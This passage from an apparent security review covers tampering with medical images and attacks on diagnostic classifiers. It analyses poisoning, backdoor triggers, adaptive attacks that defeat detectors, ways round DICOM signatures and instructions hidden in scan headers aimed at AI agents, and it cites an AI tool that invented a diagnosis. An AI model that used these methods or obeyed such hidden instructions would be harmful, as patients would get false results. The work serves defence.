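The same pipeline also corrupts images by accident. The best-measured fault is filing a scan under the wrong patient. Ueda and Morishita cite a rate of 0.075%, which would mean about 750 misfiled scans in a training set of a million images. Tridandapani and colleagues cite 67 in 1.7 million, which would mean about 39 in a set of the same size.

The higher figure is three times the number of poisoned images in the framework's example, but that many misfiled scans would probably do the model little harm. They have no common trigger, so the model doesn't learn one consistent error from them. Many still have a correct label, because the radiologist described the image that was in the file. Misfiling does more damage once the model is in use, because the result goes to the wrong person.

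Published rates for the other faults are harder to come by, but it is possible to work out what they would do.

Lost metadata can make software misread a CT scan. CT files commonly store each value with an offset, for example 1,024 above the true Hounsfield number, and the header records the offset so that software can subtract it. If a preparation step then rescales the range from −1,000 to 500 to run from 0 to 1, lung tissue at −850 Hounsfield units should become 150 ÷ 1,500 = 0.10. If the header loses the offset, the software reads the tissue as 174 and produces 1,174 ÷ 1,500 = 0.78. Everything above a true value of −524 becomes 1, including a solid nodule and the chest wall around it.

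Wrong scaling distorts measurements of size. Suppose a nodule is 10 pixels wide and the true spacing is 0.7 mm, which makes it 7 mm across. If the file gives the spacing as 1 mm in every direction, software will measure 10 mm and calculate nearly three times the true volume. The nodule would then look like a fast-growing tumour when compared with last year's scan.

**Wrong orientation.** A mirrored chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side and can place a nodule in the wrong lung. The classifier may detect disease equally well in the mirrored image, because developers often flip training images at random to add variety, as Fime and colleagues did. However, any location it reports will be wrong.

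A change in scanner settings can immediately raise a classifier's error rate on all scans from that machine. A lower radiation dose makes a CT grainier, and a different reconstruction setting makes it sharper or smoother. The images still show the anatomy correctly, but the training data may have included few like them.

Accidental pipeline faults can look like tampering. An accidental swap may leave the same file in the same place as a deliberate substitution. Software that rewrites a header or recompresses an image also changes the file's hash, as an attacker's edit would. The best clue is often the pattern across patients. A faulty setting usually affects every scan from one machine after a particular date, whereas an attack aimed at one patient affects only that patient's scans. But a single clerical error also affects one patient, so it may be impossible to tell from the images alone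 whether the change was deliberate.

Conversely, Abtahi and colleagues expect hospitals to mistake poisoning for the gradual decline in accuracy that comes with new equipment, or for known inequalities between groups of patients.

A model can acquire something close to a backdoor by accident. If one hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of the image, a model may learn to associate the mark with disease and then overestimate the risk for a healthy patient who has a portable X-ray. The mark acts as a trigger, and an attacker who discovered the connection could exploit it without poisoning the training data.

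### Poisoning compared with altering a single scan

| | Altering one scan | General degradation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before someone reads that scan | Before training, perhaps months ahead of any effect | Before training, then again to place the trigger |
| Patients affected | One | Potentially everyone whose scans the model reads | Those whose images contain the trigger |
| Control over the victim | High | Almost none | High if the attacker can place the trigger, otherwise low |
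| Repair | Restore the original or repeat the scan | Retrain the model and review past results | The same, once somebody has discovered the backdoor |

Someone who wants to harm one patient has little reason to poison a model. To use a backdoor, the attacker would need access to that patient's scan anyway, and could then forge it, which would deceive the radiologist as well. Poisoning also takes time, and the developer may discard the poisoned images or replace the model before the attacker benefits.

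A backdoor is more useful to someone authorized to submit many images, such as a clinic that wants an insurer's classifier to approve every claim. Once the model has learned the trigger, the clinic can add the same mark to each image instead of calculating a new perturbation or forging a new lesion. General degradation suits a saboteur who wants to discredit a product and doesn't care which patients are harmed.

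The biggest difference between a forged scan and a backdoored model is how hard they are to repair. A hospital that finds one forged scan can restore a backup or scan the patient again, but it has to remove a backdoor from the model itself, and the developer may struggle to trace the poisoned images because de-identification has cut their links to the originals. Tamang's software can search a training set for them, with uneven results. One of its two methods found over 99% of the poisoned X-rays at every poisoning rate tested, but it found none of the poisoned images when 10% of a set of everyday photographs was poisoned, even though that backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

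Khan and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive repair for backdoored prompts, which trains a replacement prompt on a small set of clean images and makes it differ from the suspect prompt. This reduced the backdoor's effect more consistently than filtering the images did, but it works only when the fault is in the prompt, not the main model.

Repairing the model would not correct the results it has already given. A classifier that reads 200 chest CTs a day reads about 36,000 scans in six months. If the trigger is known, the hospital can search those scans for it. Otherwise, someone may have to read them all again.

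## How plausible each route is

Researchers have made almost every kind of tampering work on stored images. How likely anyone is to do the same to a real patient's scan depends on five questions:

1. **Is there a motive?** Someone has to gain from the wrong result, or want to hurt somebody with it.
2. **Can the attacker get access?** A clinic that submits its own photographs already has access, while a stranger has to break in.
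3. **What must the attacker know?** A perturbation requires the model's parameters or a good surrogate, but a forgery requires no knowledge of the model.
4. **Is there an easier way to the same end?** Few people will forge a scan if a false billing code pays just as well.
5. **Would anyone notice the change?** This includes people who see it later, such as a surgeon or an auditor.

Reviews of the field usually concentrate on the attack itself. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025), for example, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge, goals and timing, among other things. The fourth question is what else the attacker could do, and the answer often rules out an attack that looks feasible in every other respect.

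Chang and colleagues suggest that a patient might want a false positive in order to move up a surgical waiting list. The motive is real, but the attack is implausible for a hospital scan and only slightly more plausible for a photograph taken at home for a remote consultation. The patient has no access to a CT scan that goes straight from the scanner to the archive. They could alter a home photograph, but a perturbation would require a surrogate model, and exaggerating the symptoms is much easier. A surgeon would also examine the patient before operating and might find nothing wrong.

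The five questions cover plausibility but not severity, the amount of harm an attack would do. A backdoor in a supplier's model could affect patients at 200 hospitals, but such an attack is a projection. Hospitals misfile X-rays regularly, and each error usually affects one or two people. A hospital needs to estimate both plausibility and severity to decide where to spend money, and should do so separately because a frightening outcome can make an attack seem more likely than it is.

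### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for each route falls into one of four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- A **confirmed case** is one that a court, a regulator, a health service or the affected organisation has acknowledged.
- A **demonstration on a working clinical system** is a test that researchers carried out, with permission, on equipment in everyday use.
- A **laboratory result** comes from stored images, or from software that the researchers ran themselves.
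- An **argument only** is a scenario that nobody has tested.

The study by Mirsky and colleagues contains two grades of evidence. They intercepted a scan on a working system, which was a demonstration, but their tests with radiologists gave a laboratory result. The forged mammograms of Zhou and colleagues are also a laboratory result. UPMC's 2021 press release describes the attack as simulated, which AuntMinnie's headline, *Tampered medical images can fool both AI and radiologists*, leaves out.

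A high grade establishes that something has happened, not that it happens often.

### The routes compared

| Route | Motive | Access | Knowledge of the model | Easier way? | Noticed? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation by an entitled submitter | Strong if a classifier decides payment | Already has it | Parameters or a close surrogate | Usually: a false code, or another genuine image | Unlikely in a borderline case | Laboratory |
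| Perturbation of the model's copy | Weak if a radiologist also reads the scan, stronger if nobody does | Gateway or classifier's server | Parameters or a close surrogate | Usually: change the classifier's answer | Likely if a radiologist reads the intact scan | Laboratory |
| Forgery in the archive | Rare: harm, politics or extortion | A break-in, or an insider | None | For money, yes: ransomware or data theft | Unlikely at first, likelier at the next scan | Laboratory; working hospital for interception only |
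| Substitution | Strong: billing, compensation, hiding a disease | Submitters and some insiders have it | None | Sometimes: a false code or report | Likely if someone searches for duplicates or compares earlier scans | Confirmed, against human reviewers |
| Insider alteration of reports or labels | Strong for reports, weak for labels | Part of the job | None | Seldom | Only if someone checks the image | Confirmed for reports; laboratory for labels |
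| Poisoning | Weak for one patient, stronger for a saboteur or a repeat fraudster | Training data, and usually later images for a backdoor | Little | Usually: alter the one scan that matters | Unlikely for a backdoor, likelier for general degradation | Laboratory |
| Accidental fault | None needed | None needed | None | Does not apply | Often missed at first | Confirmed |

Substitution and false reports are the two routes with confirmed cases of deliberate fraud. Neither requires knowledge of the model or, usually, a break-in. The fraud in those cases targeted people who paid or audited claims, but the same methods could work on a classifier.

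Perturbation by someone authorized to submit images could become more plausible without any technical advance. If an insurer began requiring a classifier's agreement for each code and checking that each photograph showed the right patient, a dishonest clinic would lose its easier methods of fraud and have a reason to learn about perturbations.

Chang and colleagues describe a partnership that would help a clinic that doesn't know the model's parameters. The company that hosts the model knows them, and could help dishonest doctors make healthy patients look ill for insurance claims. But the company could return a false answer without changing the image, and would need to perturb the image only if someone might rerun the model on the same file to check the result.

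### Why a criminal would probably choose ransomware

Someone who breaks into a hospital for money already has proven methods. Inside Telecom's *Hacked images can fool algorithms that detect cancer* reports that most attacks on healthcare organisations either steal patient data or lock computer systems until the victim pays. Radiology departments are particularly exposed, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), which covers a talk by four people who wrote new cybersecurity guidelines for medical imaging. Behrends, reporting on the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, describes an attack that began with one phishing email and put a county's health service back on pen and paper for months.

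Criminals could also alter scans for extortion, as in the 2019 scenario of Mirsky and colleagues. The radiologist Renato Cuocolo describes much the same scheme in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, with a criminal who sells the list of which data are still reliable. The scheme is still hypothetical, and it compares badly with ransomware in some respects. A hospital can see for itself that an archive is locked, but this criminal has to convince it that the damage is real and the list is accurate. It would also be easier for the criminal to alter two or three scans as proof and lie about the rest.

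Secretly altering images for extortion does have one advantage over ordinary ransomware. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware without paying, but to recover from secret alterations it has to know when they began. Restoring old files also wouldn't correct reports that radiologists had already written from the altered images. If backups make ordinary ransomware less profitable, some criminals may try altering images instead.

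### Counting papers

Chang and colleagues report that 43.8% of the studies they surveyed concerned evasion (their term for attacks with adversarial examples), 8.2% concerned availability, and 41.1% concerned image diagnosis. The total behind these percentages is unclear. The survey lists 101 papers by source, but no whole number of papers out of 101 gives 43.8%. All three percentages fit a total of 73, as 32, 6 and 30 papers. Since 73 of the listed papers came from Google Scholar and a preprint server, the percentages may leave out the other 28, which came from selected conferences.

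There are more than five times as many papers on evasion as on availability, but paper counts don't measure how likely an attack is. In this count, availability mostly covers poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy and inputs that make a model run slowly. A criminal who locks the whole archive also makes the classifier unavailable, but needs no machine learning to do it, so the best-documented threat to hospitals barely appears in a survey of attacks on models.

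Researchers also study the attacks they are able to test. A perturbation experiment requires a public set of images, a model and a computer. Testing an attack on a live archive requires a hospital's permission and could endanger patients. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that medical datasets are mostly private and that ethical concerns limit tests on real systems, so most of the research is done under controlled conditions that may not capture the risks in hospitals.

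The selection of papers adds another distortion. One Google Scholar search returned about 19,000 results, and the team reviewed the first ten pages and kept 46 papers. Ranking the results differently could have changed the mix of papers.

### Threat models that the survey judged unrealistic

In their survey, Chang and colleagues assessed combinations of attack and medical use by asking whether the attack had worked on similar data and models, and whether a plausible attacker would have the knowledge and access it required. If an attack required too much knowledge or access, they marked its threat model as impractical or unrealistic.

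The company that runs a model could change its parameters directly, but the survey describes this attack as generally infeasible for criminals and business competitors, who don't control the model. The survey also states that an attacker would struggle to control many training samples in a real medical setting. This point is made about a privacy attack, but it applies equally to poisoning that depends on corrupting much of the data.

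The team's own experiments show how much training data a criminal may have to corrupt to make a model generally worse without knowing anything about it. In the first test, a model outlined the liver on CT scans and was scored by the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines and equals 1 when they match exactly. Corrupting 30% of the training data lowered the score by only 0.05, to 0.86. In the second, a logistic regression model trained on clean hospital records predicted deaths with 88.5% accuracy. Flipping 30% of the labels reduced its accuracy to 83.7%, and it dropped sharply, to 19.1%, only when half the labels were wrong. A criminal with enough access to falsify half of a hospital's training labels would probably have more profitable ways to use it.

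Backdoors require less poisoned data. On heart-rhythm recordings, a short trigger had no effect when 1% of the training data contained it, but worked 97.67% of the time at 5%. Accuracy on ordinary recordings fell by about two percentage points. An attacker might manage to corrupt 5% of a small dataset, so the survey doesn't justify dismissing every kind of poisoning.

Plausibility also depends on whether the attacker has an easier method. A perturbation by a dishonest doctor can meet both of the previous criteria and still be unlikely, because the doctor could write a false report instead.

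### The incident record

As of December 4, 2026, no regulator, court or health service was known to have confirmed that anyone had altered a scan to mislead a clinical classifier. Inside Telecom also reported that there were no confirmed cases, in an undated article on the forged mammogram study.

Two sources appear to report real attacks, but neither is strong evidence of one. The entry *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards describes Tordjman's experiment, not an attack on a hospital. An article by Behrends that promises "real-world cases" mentions an abdominal CT image with a hidden instruction to call the organ healthy. That instruction closely resembles those that Clusmann and colleagues tested in experiments, so the article is weak evidence that anyone has used such an instruction on a patient's scan.

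AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an anonymous online account dated May 2026, makes a more detailed claim. It alleges that over about six weeks, someone perturbed between 340 and 400 chest X-rays on their way from the archive to a classifier at an NHS trust in the East of England. The account is labelled "Confirmed" but names neither the trust nor the vendor. It also alleges that the trust notified NHS England and two regulators, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

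One web search and two news searches on December 4, 2026 found no statement from any of them. The searches did not separately cover the regulators' websites, so they could have missed a notice there. The account is also odd, because the perturbation supposedly made the classifier confidently report no disease, yet the vendor supposedly noticed it from too many scores in the middle of the range. A perturbation that only partly worked could explain this, but AI Security Wire doesn't offer that explanation. Without confirmation, the account can't count as an event, so perturbation of the model's copy stays at the laboratory grade.

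Privacy violations are probably easier to discover than altered pixels, because hospitals record who opens or copies data. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, November 2026) reports that Weill Cornell Medicine learned of such a violation on September 6. That case concerned the use of patient information, not tampering with scans.

Accidents come to light too, sometimes by luck. A newsletter article by rationals, *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, describes a healthy London man who was invited to diabetic eye screening in 2025 because an AI tool had invented a diabetes diagnosis in a summary of his records. A member of staff spotted problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version. A nurse found the error at a routine blood test the day after the letter arrived. The error was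 in text rather than a scan, but it shows that a fabricated diagnosis can get past a human check and lead to a screening invitation without anyone intending harm.

### A worked estimate

Suppose an outsider breaks into a hospital's systems and alters a scan so that a patient gets the wrong result. The chance that this happens undetected at one hospital in one year is

$$p = a \times c \times s \times n$$

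Nobody has measured any of these four factors. The values below are inventions, chosen only to show how the calculation behaves.

- $a = 0.1$ is the chance that an intruder gains the ability to alter scans at the hospital that year.
- $c = 0.005$ is the chance that an intruder with that access chooses to alter images, instead of stealing data, locking systems or leaving.
- $s = 0.5$ is the chance that the altered scan produces the wrong result.
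- $n = 0.6$ is the chance that nobody discovers the alteration in time.

Each value is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Their product is 0.00015 cases per hospital-year, so a group of 1,000 such hospitals would have about one case every seven years.

Doubling any factor doubles the answer, so the factor with the widest range of believable values matters most. In the next table, only one factor changes at a time, over a range that is also invented.

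| Factor | Low and high values | Cases per million hospital-years |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.03 to 0.3 | 45 to 450 |
| Choice of image tampering | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 3 to 1,500 |
| Success | 0.25 to 0.9 | 75 to 270 |
| Non-detection | 0.3 to 0.9 | 75 to 225 |

The share of intruders who would want to alter scans is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. So little is known about it that it might be one in 20 or one in 10,000, which changes the result by a factor of 500.

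The probabilities of success and non-detection, by contrast, can't rise above 1. If forgeries always worked and nobody caught them, the estimate would rise from 150 to 500. Most laboratory research on forged scans bears on these two factors. CT-GAN's results with radiologists are good evidence about what happens after someone decides to forge a scan, but they barely help estimate how many people will.

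The incident record provides a rough check on the choice factor of 0.005. With the original values, each hospital would discover 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0001 cases a year, or about four cases across 5,000 hospitals over eight years. The chance of seeing no public cases would be about 2% if every discovered case became public, and about 37% if one in four did. The lack of confirmed cases therefore suggests that 0.005 may be too high, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often hospitals would disclose such a discovery.

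A clinic that submits photographs to an insurer's classifier already has access, so its access value is 1. That alone would make the estimate ten times higher, at 1,500 per million clinic-years, but the other values would change too. The choice factor would depend on how many clinics are dishonest, and on how many of those can't get what they want with a false code.

### AI agents that can hack

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have become better at breaking into computer systems. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned that advanced models could soon enable catastrophic cyberattacks on governments and businesses, according to the OECD's *Five Eyes Agencies Warn of Imminent AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how well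 agents can hack by giving them tasks in simulated networks.

Such measurements are mainly relevant to the access factor. An agent that can find a way through a hospital's network makes a break-in easier, and attackers who once needed a skilled accomplice may no longer need one. If access rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and nothing else changed, the estimate would rise from 150 to 450 cases per million hospital-years.

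But cheaper access doesn't give anyone a reason to alter a scan. If all the additional intruders wanted ransom money, hospitals would suffer more ransomware attacks, but the share of intruders who chose image tampering would fall to a third of its old value and the estimate would stay at 150.

AI agents would increase the number of forgeries if some people, such as a patient's political opponents or someone with a personal grudge, already want to alter a scan and lack only the skill. There are probably few such people, but an agent could help them both break in and prepare the forgery. It would make much less difference to a radiologist who writes false reports or a clinic that reuses an old X-ray.

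The agencies also say that the same models can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But in medical imaging, attackers may benefit sooner, because hospitals can take years to install a fix.

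## Which safeguards answer which threat

Integrity controls detect changes to a scan, while model robustness limits the harm when a misleading image still reaches the classifier. If a clinic perturbs a skin photograph before sending it to an insurer, most integrity controls will miss the change because the file arrives exactly as the clinic sent it, but a more robust classifier might still read it correctly. A more robust classifier doesn't help against a scan forged in the archive, but a signature made at the scanner would expose the edit.

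### Encrypted links, hashes and signatures

In its usual modes, TLS encrypts a scan as it travels between two machines and detects changes made on the way, so a device hidden beside a scanner could neither read the scan nor alter it unnoticed. This protection ends when the file arrives. If someone later edits the scan in the archive, TLS will not detect the edit when the scan is sent again.

A hash taken at capture can also reveal changes made to a scan in storage. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends computing a hash when a file is captured or uploaded and checking it regularly, and reports that OpenNeuro, a public collection of brain scans, does this automatically. This is meant to catch silent corruption, such as damage from a storage fault. Sabotage is harder to catch, because anyone who can change both the scan and the stored hash can make them match again. The hospital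 therefore has to prevent people who can edit scans from changing the hashes, or have the scanner sign the hashes.

A DICOM digital signature ties the hash to a particular machine or person. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), the security part of the standard, describes a method that works like this:

1. The signer's software computes a hash, $h = H(m)$, from the parts of the file it is protecting, $m$.
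2. It encrypts $h$ with a private key that only the signer holds. The result is the signature, $s$.
3. It stores $s$ in the file with a certificate, which names the signer and contains the matching public key.
4. The recipient decrypts $s$ with the public key, computes the hash of $m$ again and compares the two.

An attacker can compute the hash of an altered scan but can't sign it as the scanner without the scanner's private key. The recipient must also check that the certificate belongs to the scanner, since an attacker could sign the altered scan with a different key. The standard lets each site decide how to issue and distribute certificates.

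The 2026 edition still permits the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, although it notes that MD5's inventors advise against using MD5. Researchers can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, but matching the hash of an existing scan is much harder, so this weakness matters less for archived scans.

### One signed scan, from scanner to classifier

Suppose the smoker's chest CT comes from a scanner that signs its images. Each slice is normally a separate file, so a 600-slice scan has 600 signatures. The 2024 edition of DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* describes the scanner's signature as a way to check, at any point in a file's lifetime, that the pixel data have not changed since the file was created, but it doesn't require scanners to add one.

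The signature protects only the fields included in the hash. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, a March 2026 draft amendment to the standard by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, lists the minimum fields to sign. These include the pixels, the equipment details and the scan's identifiers, but not the part of the header that holds the patient's name and number. Someone could therefore put another patient's name on a genuine signed CT without invalidating a signature that covers only the minimum fields.

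The technologist can add a second signature when approving the images. According to DICOM, this signature shows that the pixel data are the same as those the technologist saw. Under the draft, it must also cover the values the technologist could verify, such as those shown on the screen, which would normally include the patient's name.

If the archive then passes the scan on in DICOM's bit-preserving mode, it returns every value exactly as it received it, and the scanner's signatures stay valid. In the basic mode, the archive may reformat some values, but it must remove any signatures that may have become invalid and sign whatever it could verify on arrival. The archive's signature is then the gateway's only evidence that the scan matches the original, and an attacker who controlled the archive could sign an altered scan with the archive's key.

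The classifier's server should check the signatures before the preparation software changes anything. Other legitimate changes also affect signatures, including de-identification, which DICOM describes as removing and replacing identifying fields.

| Legitimate change | Effect on the scanner's signature | How to keep the scan traceable |
|---|---|---|
| The archive trims padding or rewrites a number in another form | May break it, although the content is the same | Verify first, then sign again |
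| Software repacks compressed pixel data | May break it, although the picture is the same | Verify first, then sign again |
| A clerk corrects the patient's name | Breaks it only if it covers the name | Log the correction and have a second person sign it |
| The hospital de-identifies the scan for training | Usually breaks it, because the scan's identifiers change too | Verify, de-identify, sign the new file and keep a confidential link to the original |
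| Preparation software resamples and trims the scan | The prepared copy can't match it | Keep the verified scan and repeat the preparation if in doubt |

A valid signature proves only that the data have not changed since they were signed. It would still be valid if the wrong person had been in the scanner, or if an attacker who controlled the scanner's workstation had altered the slices before it signed them. The private key also needs protection. Zhang, Ge and colleagues mention that service or installation engineers typically set it up, so a dishonest engineer might be able to copy it.

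An attacker could also delete the signature. Because signing is optional, a file without a signature looks normal unless the recipient knows that the scanner always signs. A hospital can require signatures from its own new scanners, but not on old scans or discs from elsewhere. If one slice of a 600-slice scan is missing, the signatures on the other 599 are still valid, so the software also has to count the slices.

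### How widely hospitals sign scans

There seems to be no published count of hospitals that signed their scans in 2025 or 2026. In the undated *Why Secure DICOM is Poorly Accepted*, the security company MedCrypt calls manufacturers' support for DICOM's security features and hospitals' use of them "surprisingly limited". MedCrypt has a commercial interest in the problem, and its description covers encryption and authentication as well as signing.

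Signing scans is probably uncommon, though nobody has measured how uncommon. The draft amendment gives indirect evidence. Zhang, Ge and colleagues explain that the signature rules, written many years ago, specify a certificate format that most certificate issuers, systems and software libraries no longer support. A hospital that wanted to start signing now might therefore struggle to get suitable certificates. But the draft also discusses how to keep verifying decades of old signatures, so some signed scans presumably exist.

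### Adversarial training

Developers make a classifier more robust mainly by attacking it during training. In the notation used earlier for perturbations, adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem, as before, and the outer part is ordinary training on the worst cases the attacker would find. The model learns to give the correct label $y$ with or without the perturbation.

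Training a classifier on perturbed scans works only for the kinds of change that the developer tries, and it can't be extended to forgery. A perturbed scan of a healthy lung should still be labelled "healthy". If a developer gave that label to scans with convincing fake nodules, the model would learn to ignore real ones.

Pal and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which they altered X-rays in advance and added them to the training set with the correct labels. Their multi-disease classifier had an AUROC of 0.799 on untouched images and 0.444 under their diffusion attack. Retraining with 50% altered images raised the AUROC under that attack to 0.494, and 75% raised it to 0.536, still close to chance. Against PGD, retraining with 75% altered images raised the AUROC from 0.496 to 0.599. Smoothing or compressing the images helped even less.

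### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector is meant to recognise perturbed images so that the hospital can set them aside. Detectors often do well against standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about a detector can mount an adaptive attack, searching for a perturbation that deceives both the detector and the classifier.

*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) reports adaptive attacks on five published defences. Two of the defences included detectors for unusual activity inside the network. The others averaged several models, removed noise or changed the network's design. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures for the defended classifiers.

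| Defence and images | Untouched images | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Detector with adversarial training, chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Detector with adversarial training, retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |
| Several models averaged, lung CT slices | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Noise removal, chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
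| Changed network design, chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |

A standard test can be very misleading. The defence in the first row kept accuracy at 90.4% in such a test but was almost useless against an informed attacker. The changed network design did not help even against the standard attack, which left an undefended model with 62.3% accuracy.

Levy's group built its own versions of the defences, using different networks for two of them because the originals performed poorly on the available data. In most of the attacks, the attacker also had access to the model's parameters. But in the noise-removal test the attacker had only surrogate models, and accuracy still fell to 3%.

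Levy and colleagues recommend securing the hospital network and checking digital signatures before any analysis, instead of relying on such defences. They argue that a hospital can do this because its imaging network is a closed system in which it can track an image from creation to analysis. The internet surveys of exposed archives suggest that many such networks are less closed than they should be. An insurer can't rely on this approach if its classifier accepts images from clinics that control their own cameras.

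In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) make a much stronger claim for a new detector. Their conclusion refers to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" against it. The detector adds a little random noise to an image and runs the classifier again. The score for a clean image should barely change, while the score for a perturbed image tends to move back towards the correct answer, because the noise disrupts the pattern that misled the classifier. The detector flags an image if its score changes by more than twice the usual variation for clean images.

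In tests with three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, the detector caught an average of 94.8% of perturbed images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. These are good results against attackers who don't know about the detector, but they don't support the claim about adaptive attacks, because the tests covered four standard attacks, none designed to evade this detector. The attacks also stopped once the classifier changed its answer, which a real attacker would have no reason to do. Stopping there would leave many images only just past the cut-off, where noise can most easily push them back.

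Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that it is hard to make a perturbation that survives noise, but Levy and colleagues had already cited research from 2018 on perturbations that withstand interference. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also concede that the detector is weaker against patches. They reply that people would easily see a patch on a radiological image, but that doesn't help when no one is checking the images.

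The average detection rate leaves out attacks that failed to change the classifier's answer, which is reasonable because they do little harm. With failed attacks included, the detector caught 86.1% of attacks on one chest X-ray model. False alarms may be a bigger practical problem. A hospital that ran 200 scans a day through the detector would have to investigate about six untampered scans daily, and might never see an attack.

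### Controls on staff and training data

Because radiographers need to use the archive, a hospital can separate duties so that nobody can both alter a scan and hide the alteration. For example, it can require a second person to approve any replacement of a stored image, and keep the audit log where archive administrators can't edit it. The log should record the user's name and the file's hash before and after each change.

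Separating duties doesn't prevent fraud when the people who hold them cooperate, as the physician and the ultrasound technician did in the Wuxi case. To detect fraud like that, or a false report on a genuine scan, someone outside the group has to re-read a sample of the images, search for duplicates or look for unusual billing.

Software needs limits on its permissions too. MedicalExpo's *Do No Harm* (2026), an account of a panel at the European Congress of Radiology, reports Brendan Kelly's advice that an AI agent's permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the information it is reading. An agent that has just read a header from an outside clinic should therefore lose permission to change the archive. An instruction hidden in the header could still mislead the agent about that clinic's scan, but it could not make the agent alter other patients' records.

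Renato Cuocolo told the same congress that developers should document every transformation a training dataset undergoes. If the record includes a hash at each step, it can show when an image or label changed and who was responsible, but not whether the original data had already been falsified.

Reviewing labels at random catches widespread errors but easily misses a small attack. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is

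$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 250 images in a million are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 22% chance of including at least one. Reviewing 10,000 raises the chance to about 92%, but the reviewers would still have to recognise it. If they disagreed with 5% of the labels for ordinary reasons, the expected two or three poisoned images would be mixed in with about 500 others. It is more efficient to check labels that conflict with a biopsy, or those from a contributor whose labels differ from everyone else's.

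Developers should also test each update on a fixed set of scans that the people who prepare the training data can't change. This should reveal a general loss of accuracy, though probably not a backdoor. Hospitals can also regularly send a scan with a known result along the whole path from archive to classifier. If a software update drops the header's offset or mirrors the image, the result will change, and staff can catch the fault before it affects many patients.

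### When a radiologist's reading helps

A radiologist's reading is independent if the radiologist opens the shared copy and reaches a conclusion before seeing the classifier's answer. An independent reading is a strong safeguard against tampering with the model's copy, and it also helps against a backdoor and most perturbations. The protection isn't complete, since some of the X-rays that Pal and colleagues altered changed the clinician's interpretation too.

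The hospital gets the full benefit of a radiologist's review only if it investigates disagreements with the classifier. When a radiologist overrules the classifier, software can prepare a new model input from the image copy they share and rerun the model. If the answer changes, something probably went wrong in the model's original input. If it stays the same, the model may have made an ordinary mistake, or the shared copy may contain a perturbation.

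If someone has forged the shared copy of a scan, agreement between the radiologist and the classifier means little because both read the same forgery, as would a second radiologist. The hospital needs evidence from another source, such as an earlier scan, a digital signature, a biopsy or a repeat scan. A repeat scan exposes a radiologist's false report as well as a forged image, but a repeat CT gives the patient more radiation, so doctors would normally reserve it for results that lead to surgery or don't fit the patient's symptoms.

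### What regulators require

Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers seeking authorisation for internet-capable devices to submit a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the software components. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued as final guidance in June 2025, recommends ways to comply, including checks that incoming data have not changed. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued as a draft in January 2025, deals with poisoning and evasion. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. Manufacturers should check for later versions of both documents.

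Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, compromised pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Most diagnostic classifiers count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them as medical devices.

The AI Act is final, but these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers still have to meet the security requirements of the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

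Article 15 and the FDA's guidance apply to the companies that make classifiers. Neither obliges a hospital to sign its scans, so a manufacturer could comply fully and still sell a classifier that reads forged scans from an unprotected archive.

### Safeguards against threats

In this matrix, "partly" means that a safeguard works only under some conditions or catches only some cases. "Record checks" are comparisons with earlier scans, searches for duplicates, and audits of logs and billing. "Data and update controls" are checks of dataset provenance, label review, and tests after each update. The last column shows the main remaining gap.

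| Threat | Encrypted links | Signature at capture | Robust training or detector | Independent reading | Record checks | Data and update controls | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image from an entitled submitter | No | Only if the camera signs and the submitter can't get the key | Partly | Partly | Seldom | No | Borderline diagnoses that nobody reads again |
| Tampering with the model's copy | In transit only | Partly, by allowing a clean rerun | Perturbations only, and partly | Yes | No | No | Unattended use without reruns |
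| Forgery in the shared copy | In transit only | Yes, if recipients reject unsigned files | No | No | Partly | No | Old and imported scans without signatures |
| Substitution in the archive | In transit only | Partly, since the name may be unsigned | No | Partly | Yes, if earlier scans exist | No | First-time patients |
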